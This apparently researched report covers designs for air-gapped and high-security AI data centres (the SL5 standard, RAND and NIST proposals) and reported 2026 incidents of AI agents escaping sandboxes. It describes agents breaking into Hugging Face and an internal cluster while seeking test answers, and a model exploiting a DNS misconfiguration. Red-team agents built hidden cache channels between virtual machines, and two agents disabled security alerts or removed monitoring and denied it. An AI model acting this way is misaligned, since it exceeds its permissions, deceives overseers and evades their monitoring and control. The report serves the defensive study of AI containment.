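Limits on outbound bandwidth do not stop someone from carrying out a drive. An employee who leaves an eight-hour shift with a terabyte of data on a drive has moved it at an average of 278 megabits per second, almost three times the speed of a 100-megabit link. Greenblatt's plan therefore included a single entrance, searches of everyone who left, and maintenance crews whose members would watch each other. Once the valuable model was inside, no equipment would ever leave.

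A bandwidth cap does not stop harmful commands either, since they take a fraction of a second to send. To block them, the operator has to restrict which outside computers the machines inside can contact.

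## Designs for physically isolated AI data centres, 2024 to 2026

The surest way to restrict which outside computers a machine can contact is to connect it to none of them. RAND made an isolated network part of SL5 in 2024, when it thought that level was not yet achievable. Two groups have since published designs for isolated AI data centres, one for developing new models and the other for running a finished one. A NIST draft from July 2026 covers data centres that stay connected and relies much more on software.

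### An air-gapped network for developing models

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their SL5 standard in March 2026. They wrote it mainly for a company whose models are close to doing AI research without people. They expect such a company to gain more from this research than from selling access to its best model, so it could give up those sales and keep the model off the internet. Their network design therefore includes no public service.

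The wider part, called the SL5 Network, contains the researchers' workstations, code and experiments. It also contains weight enclaves, which are isolated groups of machines that hold the protected models. Any system that reads the weights directly must be in an enclave, whether it is used to train a model, run it or study its inner workings. Each enclave must stay within a single facility, and no network link may join two enclaves directly.

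A model in an enclave could still run experiments:

1. The model writes a plan. The enclave strips out the model's private reasoning, to save outgoing capacity.
2. The plan crosses a link whose hardware limits how fast data can leave.
3. In the wider network, a less capable model turns the plan into code and runs it in a confined environment.
4. The results return to the enclave.

Untested code therefore runs only on machines that do not hold the weights.

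| Requirement | Main threat | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| No connection to outside networks | Remote attackers, and data leaving over the internet | The absence of a cable or radio link |
| Only approved, signed code in an enclave | An attacker who has taken over a researcher's computer | Software that checks signatures, and secrecy of the signing keys |
| A hardware cap on data leaving an enclave | Theft of weights by someone who controls the software | The link's maximum speed |
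| Encrypted drives for transfers above the cap | Theft or copying on the journey | The encryption, and protection of its keys |
| Two encryptors from different suppliers on links between sites | Tapping of the line, or a flaw in one supplier's device | The code in at least one of the two |
| Shielded rooms and racks | Radio signals that reveal data | Metal enclosures that stay closed |
| Two vetted people present at all times | A dishonest employee or technician | Good vetting, and no collusion |
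| A separate staging area for outside data | Poisoned training data and hostile instructions | Physical separation at first, then screening software and reviewers |

About half of these requirements depend on software. The signature check is the most exposed, because an attacker who obtains a signing key can approve a program that copies the weights. The hardware cap is meant to slow the theft even after the other protections have failed. Thiergart and colleagues let each company set the cap according to the size of its model. They warn that it works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave the data centre.

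The term "air-gapped" applies only loosely to a network with several sites. NIST's definition excludes any physical connection, but the SL5 Network may link an office in San Francisco to distant data centres over encrypted lines. An attacker can reach those lines, so the isolation between sites is a software boundary.

Using two encryptors adds protection because the inner one encrypts the traffic and the outer one encrypts it again. An attacker who breaks into the outer device finds data that is still encrypted. One who breaks into the inner device can read the traffic but cannot simply send it out in readable form, because everything passes through the outer device. Thiergart and colleagues say it remains an open question whether even this arrangement can protect long-distance links from a state attacker.

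The rooms follow US rules for places that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and nobody may bring in a wireless device, camera or microphone. Racks in the enclaves must also weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, across a wide range of frequencies. The shielding is partly a precaution against an advanced AI, which could send messages by varying a machine's emissions.

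Encrypted drives that carry files into an isolated data centre can also carry malware, as removable drives did with Agent.btz and Stuxnet. Encryption prevents others from reading a lost or stolen drive, but it does not remove malicious code that was already in the files.

### RAND's building for a finished model

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design with a narrower purpose, protecting a trained model while it responds to queries. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, uses data diodes to make traffic flow one way, and relies on formally verified protocols for messages between the parts. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design or program meets its specification for every possible input, not just the inputs tested.

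A simple arrangement of these components, given here as an illustration, would handle a question like this:

1. A user's terminal sends the question to an entry computer, which converts it to plain text of limited length and transmits it through an inward diode.
2. A small verified program on the other side rejects anything that does not fit the format. It has no access to the weights.
3. The program passes the text to the machines that run the model. Their software is fixed, and they have no other network connection.
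4. The answer goes to a separate exit program, also verified, which checks its format and length and limits how fast answers can leave.
5. An outward diode carries the answer to an exit computer, which delivers it to the user.

The two diodes form a two-way path, so an attacker could still send out stolen weights disguised as answers. The diodes ensure that all incoming data passes the entry check and all outgoing data passes the exit check. An attacker who takes over the entry computer cannot use it to read anything from inside.

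The proofs can show that the exit program never sends a badly formed message or exceeds its rate, but not that a well-written answer contains no hidden data. Even if each component behaves exactly as proven, the whole system may remain unpredictable, a problem Anjana Rajan of Atalanta raised in a keynote abstract published by seL4 (2026), the project behind a widely used verified kernel.

A small group of users makes the rate limit much more effective than it is for a public chatbot. Suppose 10,000 officials each ask 100 questions a day and receive answers of 500 tokens. At two bytes per token, this comes to 1 gigabyte a day. If the operator caps the outward link at that amount, a thief would need 1,000 days to send a terabyte of weights. Compressing the weights by a factor of 16 would reduce this to about 62 days. At a large public service, a thief could send the uncompressed weights in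 about a day.

RAND concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the building unsuitable for general use, and recommends such buildings for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company could not use one to run a chatbot that searches the web or to give software developers a new version every week.

Comer and Young's slide presentation *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (March 2026) explains the reasoning behind similar choices. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young started from the losses that a data centre must prevent, then removed every step and feature it could do without. The resulting data centre would tolerate delays and work intermittently, run fixed software without networking, accept few physical deliveries and have hardly any staff on site. They thought that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre had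 "limited upside".

RAND says that operators could build these facilities today with proven technologies, although two years earlier it had judged SL5 unattainable. The assessment changed largely because the task is narrower. A building that only runs a finished model needs no researchers, new code or training data. No one has yet tested the claim in practice, and RAND recommends detailed design work and prototypes as the next step.

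### NIST's draft for connected data centres

Guo and Tomlinson start from a data centre that many customers share and reach over the internet. They describe firewalls and virtual private networks as "often inadequate" against internal threats, stolen credentials and attacks through suppliers.

They recommend zero trust, with checks based on a hardware root of trust to make them harder to spoof. They also favour confidential computing and want a person to give final approval for critical actions such as deploying a new model.

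These recommendations mostly address different attackers from those in the SL5 standard. Zero trust limits what a customer, an employee or a thief with a stolen password can do in a working service. Thiergart and colleagues assume a state attacker who may control the service's software or have tampered with the chips. If such an attacker can forge a chip's attestation, a zero-trust system may grant access, but the lack of a cable and the hardware cap still limit what data can leave. A zero-trust system could stop an authorised researcher from opening a file without a good reason, which an air gap cannot do.

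An operator can combine the two approaches. The SL5 standard supplements NIST's general catalogue of security controls and requires a root of trust in every accelerator that handles protected weights. Guo and Tomlinson accept some physical measures, such as air gaps for certain training data and rate-limited gateways for high-security sites. They say little about guarded rooms or vetting because a separate project covers buildings, staff and suppliers.

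The two documents conflict over live data. In the NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson treat it as normal for an AI service to fetch company documents or real-time information from outside before it answers. Under the SL5 standard, outside data must stay in a staging area until it passes screening. A company could follow the NIST draft for the models it sells and the SL5 standard for the one it keeps to itself, but it could not follow both for the same copy of a model.

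The NIST draft is voluntary. It follows a request in the US government's AI Action Plan for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and public comments closed on 25 September 2026. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* suggests that government contracts may incorporate the final version, as they have earlier NIST publications. One set of rules probably cannot serve every data centre. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank FAI, treats the sites that train leading models as a distinct class because they concentrate so much value and attract state attackers.

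### Air-gapped clouds for governments

Isolated clouds have existed for more than a decade. Amazon opened one for US intelligence agencies in 2014 and another for work at the lower Secret level in 2017. Microsoft opened a Top Secret cloud in 2021. Their operators have kept virtual machines, storage and security updates working without an internet connection, so an isolated data centre can still run cloud software.

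Some of these clouds also run large AI models. In May 2024 a Microsoft executive, William Chappell, said the company had put GPT-4 into an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies after 18 months of work. The model was static, meaning it could read users' files but did not learn from them or from the internet. About 10,000 people could in principle use it.

This is good evidence that an organisation can run a finished model behind an air gap. The weights can enter once, on a drive or through an inward diode, and the software can then stay the same for months. For customers, isolation may even be the main attraction. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) calls air-gapped AI systems a strategic necessity because of concerns about privacy, security and control over data. These concerns are about what users reveal to a cloud provider, whereas an AI company worries about losing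 its model.

Government clouds are weaker evidence that an isolated network can keep weights from a determined insider. They are disconnected from the internet, but many people use them from terminals in many places, and the documents that reached WikiLeaks came from a classified network. For this reason, the SL5 standard adds a second boundary around the weights. Government clouds also depend on staff whom the state has vetted using records that a private company cannot see.

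The scale of physically isolated AI data centres is growing. Amazon said in November 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of extra computing capacity for US agencies, although part of this is for a government cloud that is not air-gapped. For comparison, Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) cites an estimate of 751 megawatts for Project Rainier, a single site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic.

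A data centre that trains frontier models is much harder to isolate. Researchers constantly change the code, bring in new data and run many experiments at once, and a large cluster needs repairs every day. Most of the burden of isolation comes from these activities.

### Training in one place

The SL5 standard might make training across several sites impossible. Enclaves at different sites could exchange only small amounts of data over the network, and couriers would have to carry the rest on encrypted drives.

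Couriers can carry enough data between sites on drives, but ordinary training needs more frequent exchanges. A courier who takes ten hours to deliver 100 terabytes moves it at an average of 22 gigabits per second. If each round of calculation takes ten seconds, sites linked by a network combine their results 8,640 times a day, compared with once a day by daily courier.

Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of sites synchronising once a day during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It suits slow exchanges better than other training because each site can generate attempts on its own for a long time. But those attempts would come from an increasingly outdated version of the model, and nobody has established how much this would slow its progress.

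Confining a company to one isolated site limits it less if the site is large enough. Project Rainier has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, so a company with a single site of that size could still train very large models, though it might fall behind a competitor that joins several such sites together.

Concentrating the work also makes sabotage more attractive. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security. The attacks caused regional outages. An air gap does not protect against drones, so a company whose only weight enclave is in one building could lose months of work in such an attack. It could keep an encrypted copy of the weights elsewhere, but this would give thieves another place to target.

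### Debugging, repairs and outside data

The SL5 standard bans interactive programming inside an enclave. An engineer whose training run has crashed cannot open a terminal there and try changes until one works. Someone has to reproduce the fault outside, write a fix, test it and have it signed.

Suppose a fault stops a run on 100,000 accelerators that cost $2 an hour each. If the fix takes a day instead of an hour to reach them, the idle machines cost an extra $4.6 million. The company could shorten the delay by keeping a small cluster with a less valuable model in the wider network, where engineers can experiment freely. Some faults appear only at full scale, though, and would still be slow to fix.

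Security updates must go through the same process, which delays them. The delay matters less than it would for an internet-facing firewall, because remote attackers cannot reach the enclave directly. Updates are among the few things that regularly enter the enclave, so an attacker may try to corrupt them at the supplier.

Each repair needs two vetted people. If 3 per cent of 471,000 processors failed each year, technicians would have to replace about 39 a day. At an hour per repair, this would take 78 person-hours a day, or about ten eight-hour shifts. The wages would be small compared with the cost of the site, but finding enough people who can pass the checks is difficult, since anyone without the highest clearance needs a constant escort who has it.

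Outside data is a harder problem because a few bad files can do lasting damage. Research described by Help Net Security found that the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model stays almost constant regardless of the training set's size. If an attack needs 250 poisoned documents and the attacker plants 5,000 on the web, screening that catches 95 per cent of them still lets through the 250 needed.

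Thiergart and colleagues require automated screening of the data and human review of anything suspicious. The air gap gives the company time for these checks, but they acknowledge that the best available methods do not work well enough against skilled attackers.

### Staff, buildings and chips

The SL5 standard sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. People at the highest level, who handle the weights, give interviews that investigators verify and are checked again every 13 months. They also accept restrictions on where they can work after they leave. The company would collect their details on a form modelled on the one for US security clearances, but could check them only against sources that a private firm may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether this is enough against a foreign intelligence service without government help. They also leave open how to vet foreign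 researchers and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring they want.

Isolation also restricts what employees can tell each other. A bandwidth cap cannot protect the ideas behind a training method. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes dividing these ideas among groups of staff and limiting the places where anyone can find a complete account. According to the paper, the higher levels of protection are likely to involve major organisational trade-offs, such as isolated facilities and intensive vetting. Researchers who cannot discuss each other's work are likely to make slower progress.

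Power and cooling lines are much easier to plan before construction, because engineers have to bring them through the shielding without letting radio signals escape. Racks for AI accelerators consume between 30 and 250 kilowatts each, and those above 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, according to Help Net Security. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding, or whether an enclave should have its own rack, room or building.

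Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, fears that companies are building dozens of sites that nobody could adapt later, which he called "stranded assets" in an interview for TIME's *Exclusive Report* in April 2025. He may be too pessimistic about some measures. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) considers protections that an operator could add to an existing data centre to guard against covert signals, although the paper is about verifying international agreements on how countries use AI chips.

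Equipment shortages add to the delay. The Gladstone report found that many critical components came mostly or only from China and that some had waiting times of several years. It also describes, with the details removed, an attack costing about $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months or more. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research institute IAPS, recommends that the US government map these supply chains and discourage the use of Chinese components. That could make the sites safer, but probably also slower and more expensive to build.

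Accelerators may take the longest to meet the SL5 standard, which requires a chip that can block the rest of the server from reading or changing its memory, whatever software the server runs. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area in the main processor for this, and researchers defeated that protection in 2025.

Another gap is that an attacker who controls the order in which permitted operations run can combine individually harmless ones to steal the weights. One approved program might copy a block of weights into the area for finished answers, and another might then send out whatever that area contains. Thiergart and colleagues see two possible remedies. The accelerator's firmware could accept only an approved sequence of operations, or engineers could merge many small operations into one larger program and check that it leaks nothing. The second remedy does not need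 the chip maker's help, but most of the other missing features do, and the maker has to include them before it sends the design to the factory.

### Where the laboratories stand

Published estimates agree that no leading AI company has reached SL5. The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the standard, says so in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* and thinks companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5 unless they change course. Its members include security staff from AI companies, so it has better information than most outsiders, but it also has a reason to stress the need for its own work.

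The Gladstone report, which followed a year of research and a visit to one company's data centre, judged that Chinese spies could get into all the top American AI data centres. Gladstone told TIME that it had learned of one attack that stole intellectual property from such a site. It did not name the company attacked, so outsiders cannot check the account.

Most companies seem to be working on lower security levels. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that the leading developers were moving from SL2 to SL3. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for that level, which RAND expects a company could introduce in six to 12 months. A company can reach SL3 without rebuilding its data centres.

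SL5 has a much longer timetable. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be ready for it by 2028 or 2029 and able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. They cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028, so the protection could arrive after the models that need it most. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed to the standard, but according to the acknowledgements, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

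*Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a post addressed to heads of security, recommends projects that prepare a laboratory for an air-gapped network and can start before it commits to the whole design. If the laboratory waits until the danger is urgent, its engineers will have to accept whatever tools the security team can assemble quickly, and their work will suffer more.

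## AI agents inside the boundary and the move to offline training, 2026

An AI agent starts inside the boundary, where its operator gives it tools and lets it run code. If it misbehaves, it can use whatever connections its work requires.

Agents can also make far more attempts than a person could. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the confined virtual computer in which an agent works, but that a newer model often kept trying. If each task gives an agent a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a gap in the boundary, the chance that at least one agent finds it over 10,000 independent tasks is about 63 per cent. If the agents can exchange messages, an agent that finds the gap can tell the others.

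### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking tests of their hacking skills in sandboxes that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. The sandboxes could still contact an internal service that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection for downloading them. The boundary failed at this shared service, which agents used to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another.

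An agent first gained internet access through the service on 26 May. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of the service in early July did not know about the agents' message board. Staff repaired the service and resumed the tests. By 8 July agents were back on the internet, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An alert that day led to an investigation, which on 20 July connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in, 55 days after the first unintended connection. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

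Nobody had ordered the attack. The agents were looking for answers to test questions. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most agents already had the correct answer but wrongly believed that the scoring required more, so the attack did not improve their results. A boundary therefore has to withstand agents doing ordinary assignments as well as agents that a hostile person has hijacked.

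OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Under its new network rules, a break-in to one workload or supporting service should not be enough to open a route to the internet.

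OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which now uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. After an alert about a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and should pause the run if they cannot. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

### Misconfigured tests elsewhere

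On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The test configuration failed as a boundary because it left real organisations within the models' reach. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* says that Anthropic's disclosures of unintended actions, some against US government websites, led the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems.

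The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in a hacking exercise that began on 25 July. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. The written task had listed the permitted networks and named several systems as off limits. Written limits work only if the model follows them, so they are a weaker barrier than a filter that blocks the traffic.

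Specialists who build agents for cyber defence told Axios that such escapes were nothing new (*AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, 2026). They were more surprised that AI companies lacked the controls to notice the escapes as they happened. Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had also reported agents breaking out of containment.

### The misconfiguration of 20 September

By September, OpenAI had set up an offline environment for training its most advanced models. On 20 September, a research model found a way out of it while trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues. The filtering of DNS, the service that translates website names into network addresses, failed because a configuration error let DNS requests leave the environment. The model used this limited connection to send questions to a public chatbot.

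Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected the behaviour in less than 15 minutes and that a person began to review it soon afterwards. The automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later. In that time a link limited to 1 megabit per second could carry 1.1 gigabytes, or more than 100,000 commands of 10 kilobytes each. A quick alert therefore gives little protection if nobody stops the agent, even though the September connection was much narrower than an ordinary link.

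OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers. Either layer alone would have prevented that escape, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). The company decided not to resume training that model and paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after 11 days.

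### A stored copy of the web

On 23 October OpenAI explained its new approach in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its frontier models now train without live internet access. They learn to search and browse in what OpenAI calls an offline world, which consists largely of web pages stored and indexed in advance. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* says OpenAI also uses simulated internet environments.

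Agents still have browsers and coding tools, but they can communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised. The company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". It will keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company did not describe those safeguards.

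The stored copy makes filtering much simpler. If agents have no legitimate reason to contact the internet, the operator can block all their requests and treat any attempt to connect as a warning sign. A filter for agents that need the live web has to distinguish harmless requests from attacks, often to the same site. However, models may learn less from stored pages than from websites that change and respond. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* notes that nobody yet knows how the results will compare.

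### A software boundary with connections left open

OpenAI enforces its isolation mainly through software. Exame reports that the infrastructure is still physically connected because OpenAI needs some connections to operate it. Diario TI adds that monitoring the experiments also requires outside links. It lists the layers of protection as restricted containers, small virtual machines, identity checks, traffic filters, divisions within the network and systems that stop dangerous runs. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that OpenAI's researchers still control their experiments remotely.

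A later description, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), sounds stricter. It refers to "network and cloud perimeters" that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. But a cloud perimeter is normally a set of software rules, and OpenAI does not claim in the post to have removed the cables. There appears to be no public information on which devices enforce the perimeter, or on whether any of the remaining links is one-way or has a hardware cap. On the available evidence, an agent that took over enough of the software could still find a physical path out.

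### What OpenAI's red-teaming found

During the pause, OpenAI assigned teams of its own agents to attack copies of its research infrastructure, a practice called red-teaming. The agents' objectives were to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate with agents in other sandboxes. The tests used hundreds of billions of tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*. OpenAI gave the agents source code, configuration details and descriptions of possible weaknesses, so they had much more information at the start than an agent in training normally would.

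The agents escaped from virtual machines by combining several flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet through internal services that still had limited outside access, the same weakness as in the package service in July. They also discovered a flaw in Brotli, a compression program built into much of the software that runs websites. The flaw could let an attacker run their own code on a vulnerable machine. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version, so users of the released versions remained exposed until October.

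Agents in separate virtual machines also exchanged test secrets without a network connection or a shared file, by affecting and measuring the speed of the processor cache that the machines shared. In other tests, agents passed messages through shared storage and competition for processor time. OpenAI usually told the agents which channel to try. Most of the channels were slow, but even a slow channel can carry a password or key.

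Such a channel does not reach the outside world by itself, but it could help agents coordinate, or let an isolated agent pass data to a program on the same server that has an outside connection. Putting the agent and the program on separate servers would remove the shared cache. OpenAI instead added checks for secret cooperation to its monitoring.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our ...". Routes that are difficult to exploit or that would trigger an alert could still exist. In September, the agent continued for more than two hours even though the alert worked.

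These findings come from OpenAI's own tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research found several other weaknesses in the company's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they reported on 22 October.

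### Anthropic's restrictions in October

Anthropic also restricted internet access in October, about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Clubic says that Anthropic cut off all its internal evaluations, whereas The New Indian Express describes a restriction on its newest models. The first would also cover tests of older models, and the second might extend beyond evaluations. Neither account establishes whether Anthropic blocked access with software or removed physical connections. Neither company appears to have announced by December 2026 that it was easing its restrictions, and OpenAI's November post still described training without live internet access.

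### Which measures would have stopped each event

The table compares four measures, assuming that each was working and that the operator had not made the same mistake in it. It lists the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster and the break-in at Hugging Face separately. It also includes the cache messages from the red-teaming because they show the limits of all four measures.

| Event | Firewall box on the outside connection | Bandwidth limit | DPU rule | No cable to the outside |
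|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach Hugging Face, July | Only if it restricted the package service to safe destinations | No | Only if it covered the package service as well as the agents' servers | Yes |
| Agents take over an OpenAI research cluster, July | Probably not, because the target was inside | No | Possibly, by blocking connections between internal systems | Probably not |
| Anthropic's models reach real organisations during tests | Yes, if it blocked outgoing connections by default | No | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
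| A model reaches a chatbot, 20 September | Only if it also filtered DNS requests | No | Only if it also filtered DNS requests | Yes |
| Agents exchange messages through a shared cache, red-teaming | No | No | No | No |

A bandwidth limit would have done little in any of these cases because the questions and commands were so small. It could have reduced how much data the agents took from Hugging Face, but it could not have prevented them from breaking in.

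How well the firewall box and the DPU protect the data centre depends on how narrow their rules are. A list of approved websites might well have included Hugging Face, because developers often download models and data from it. Under a stricter arrangement, operators would copy approved packages into the data centre in advance and give the package service no live connection. Either device could then block all the service's outgoing traffic.

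Physically disconnecting the data centre from outside networks would have stopped all three escapes, including the two that began with configuration errors, but only if the operator also removed indirect routes, such as a storage service or an administrator's computer with its own internet connection. The agents could still have exchanged messages through the package service and attacked other machines inside the data centre.

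### The argument over a full air gap

Some specialists think the incidents justify complete isolation. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, called for air-gapped networks, according to ZURB's *OpenAI's test model hacked Hugging Face*. She expects companies to avoid the expense until someone forces them to accept it. Heather Ceylan, head of security at the software company Box, wanted companies to find and close every network route out of their test systems, using either software or cabling.

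Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October 2026 that a full air gap would in effect require research teams to move into data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. He called this a huge overhead and was unsure that the security benefit would justify it for a company that acted alone.

An anonymous OpenAI security engineer gave a related reason in September. Training runs need many tools and resources, and thousands of researchers constantly create, change and test the environments models work in. The engineer still considered secure sandboxing solvable, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

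Adler's overhead comes largely from the researchers' computers. If a researcher's laptop connects to both the cluster and the internet, an agent that takes over the laptop can reach the internet. The company therefore has to bring its researchers to the cluster or give them separate computers on a closed network. The SL5 standard takes the second approach, which avoids moving everyone to Iowa but relies on encryption between sites and still slows the researchers' work.

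OpenAI's offline world shows that frontier training can continue without live web pages, which weakens one argument against an air gap. People still need connections to control and monitor the work, but far fewer of them. However, Adler and Biderman both expect cost to discourage companies from isolating themselves voluntarily. They disagree mainly about whether the extra protection is worth it, and the incidents support Biderman's view more strongly on escapes to the internet than on attacks between machines inside the boundary.

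### Products that need the internet

AI products are harder to isolate from the internet than training is. Customers have to send requests to the machines that hold the weights, and OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* argues that nearly all of the weights' benefit to society comes from their online use. An agent that books a journey or tests a live website also has to contact computers outside the company, so it cannot rely on a stored copy of the web.

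OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it has the least evidence about how a model behaves. As the model gains wider access, the company relies more on product controls and on the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Offline training can therefore protect outsiders while OpenAI gathers evidence about the model's behaviour, but it cannot confine the model after release.

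Employees also use models for practical work before their public release. In early October, two OpenAI agents weakened the company's monitoring during internal programming tasks, according to Clubic. One disabled alerts to the security team, and the other removed its monitoring software and then denied it. OpenAI said both had interpreted ordinary programming instructions as permission. The offline training policy did not cover this work, and an air gap around the training cluster would not have stopped either agent.
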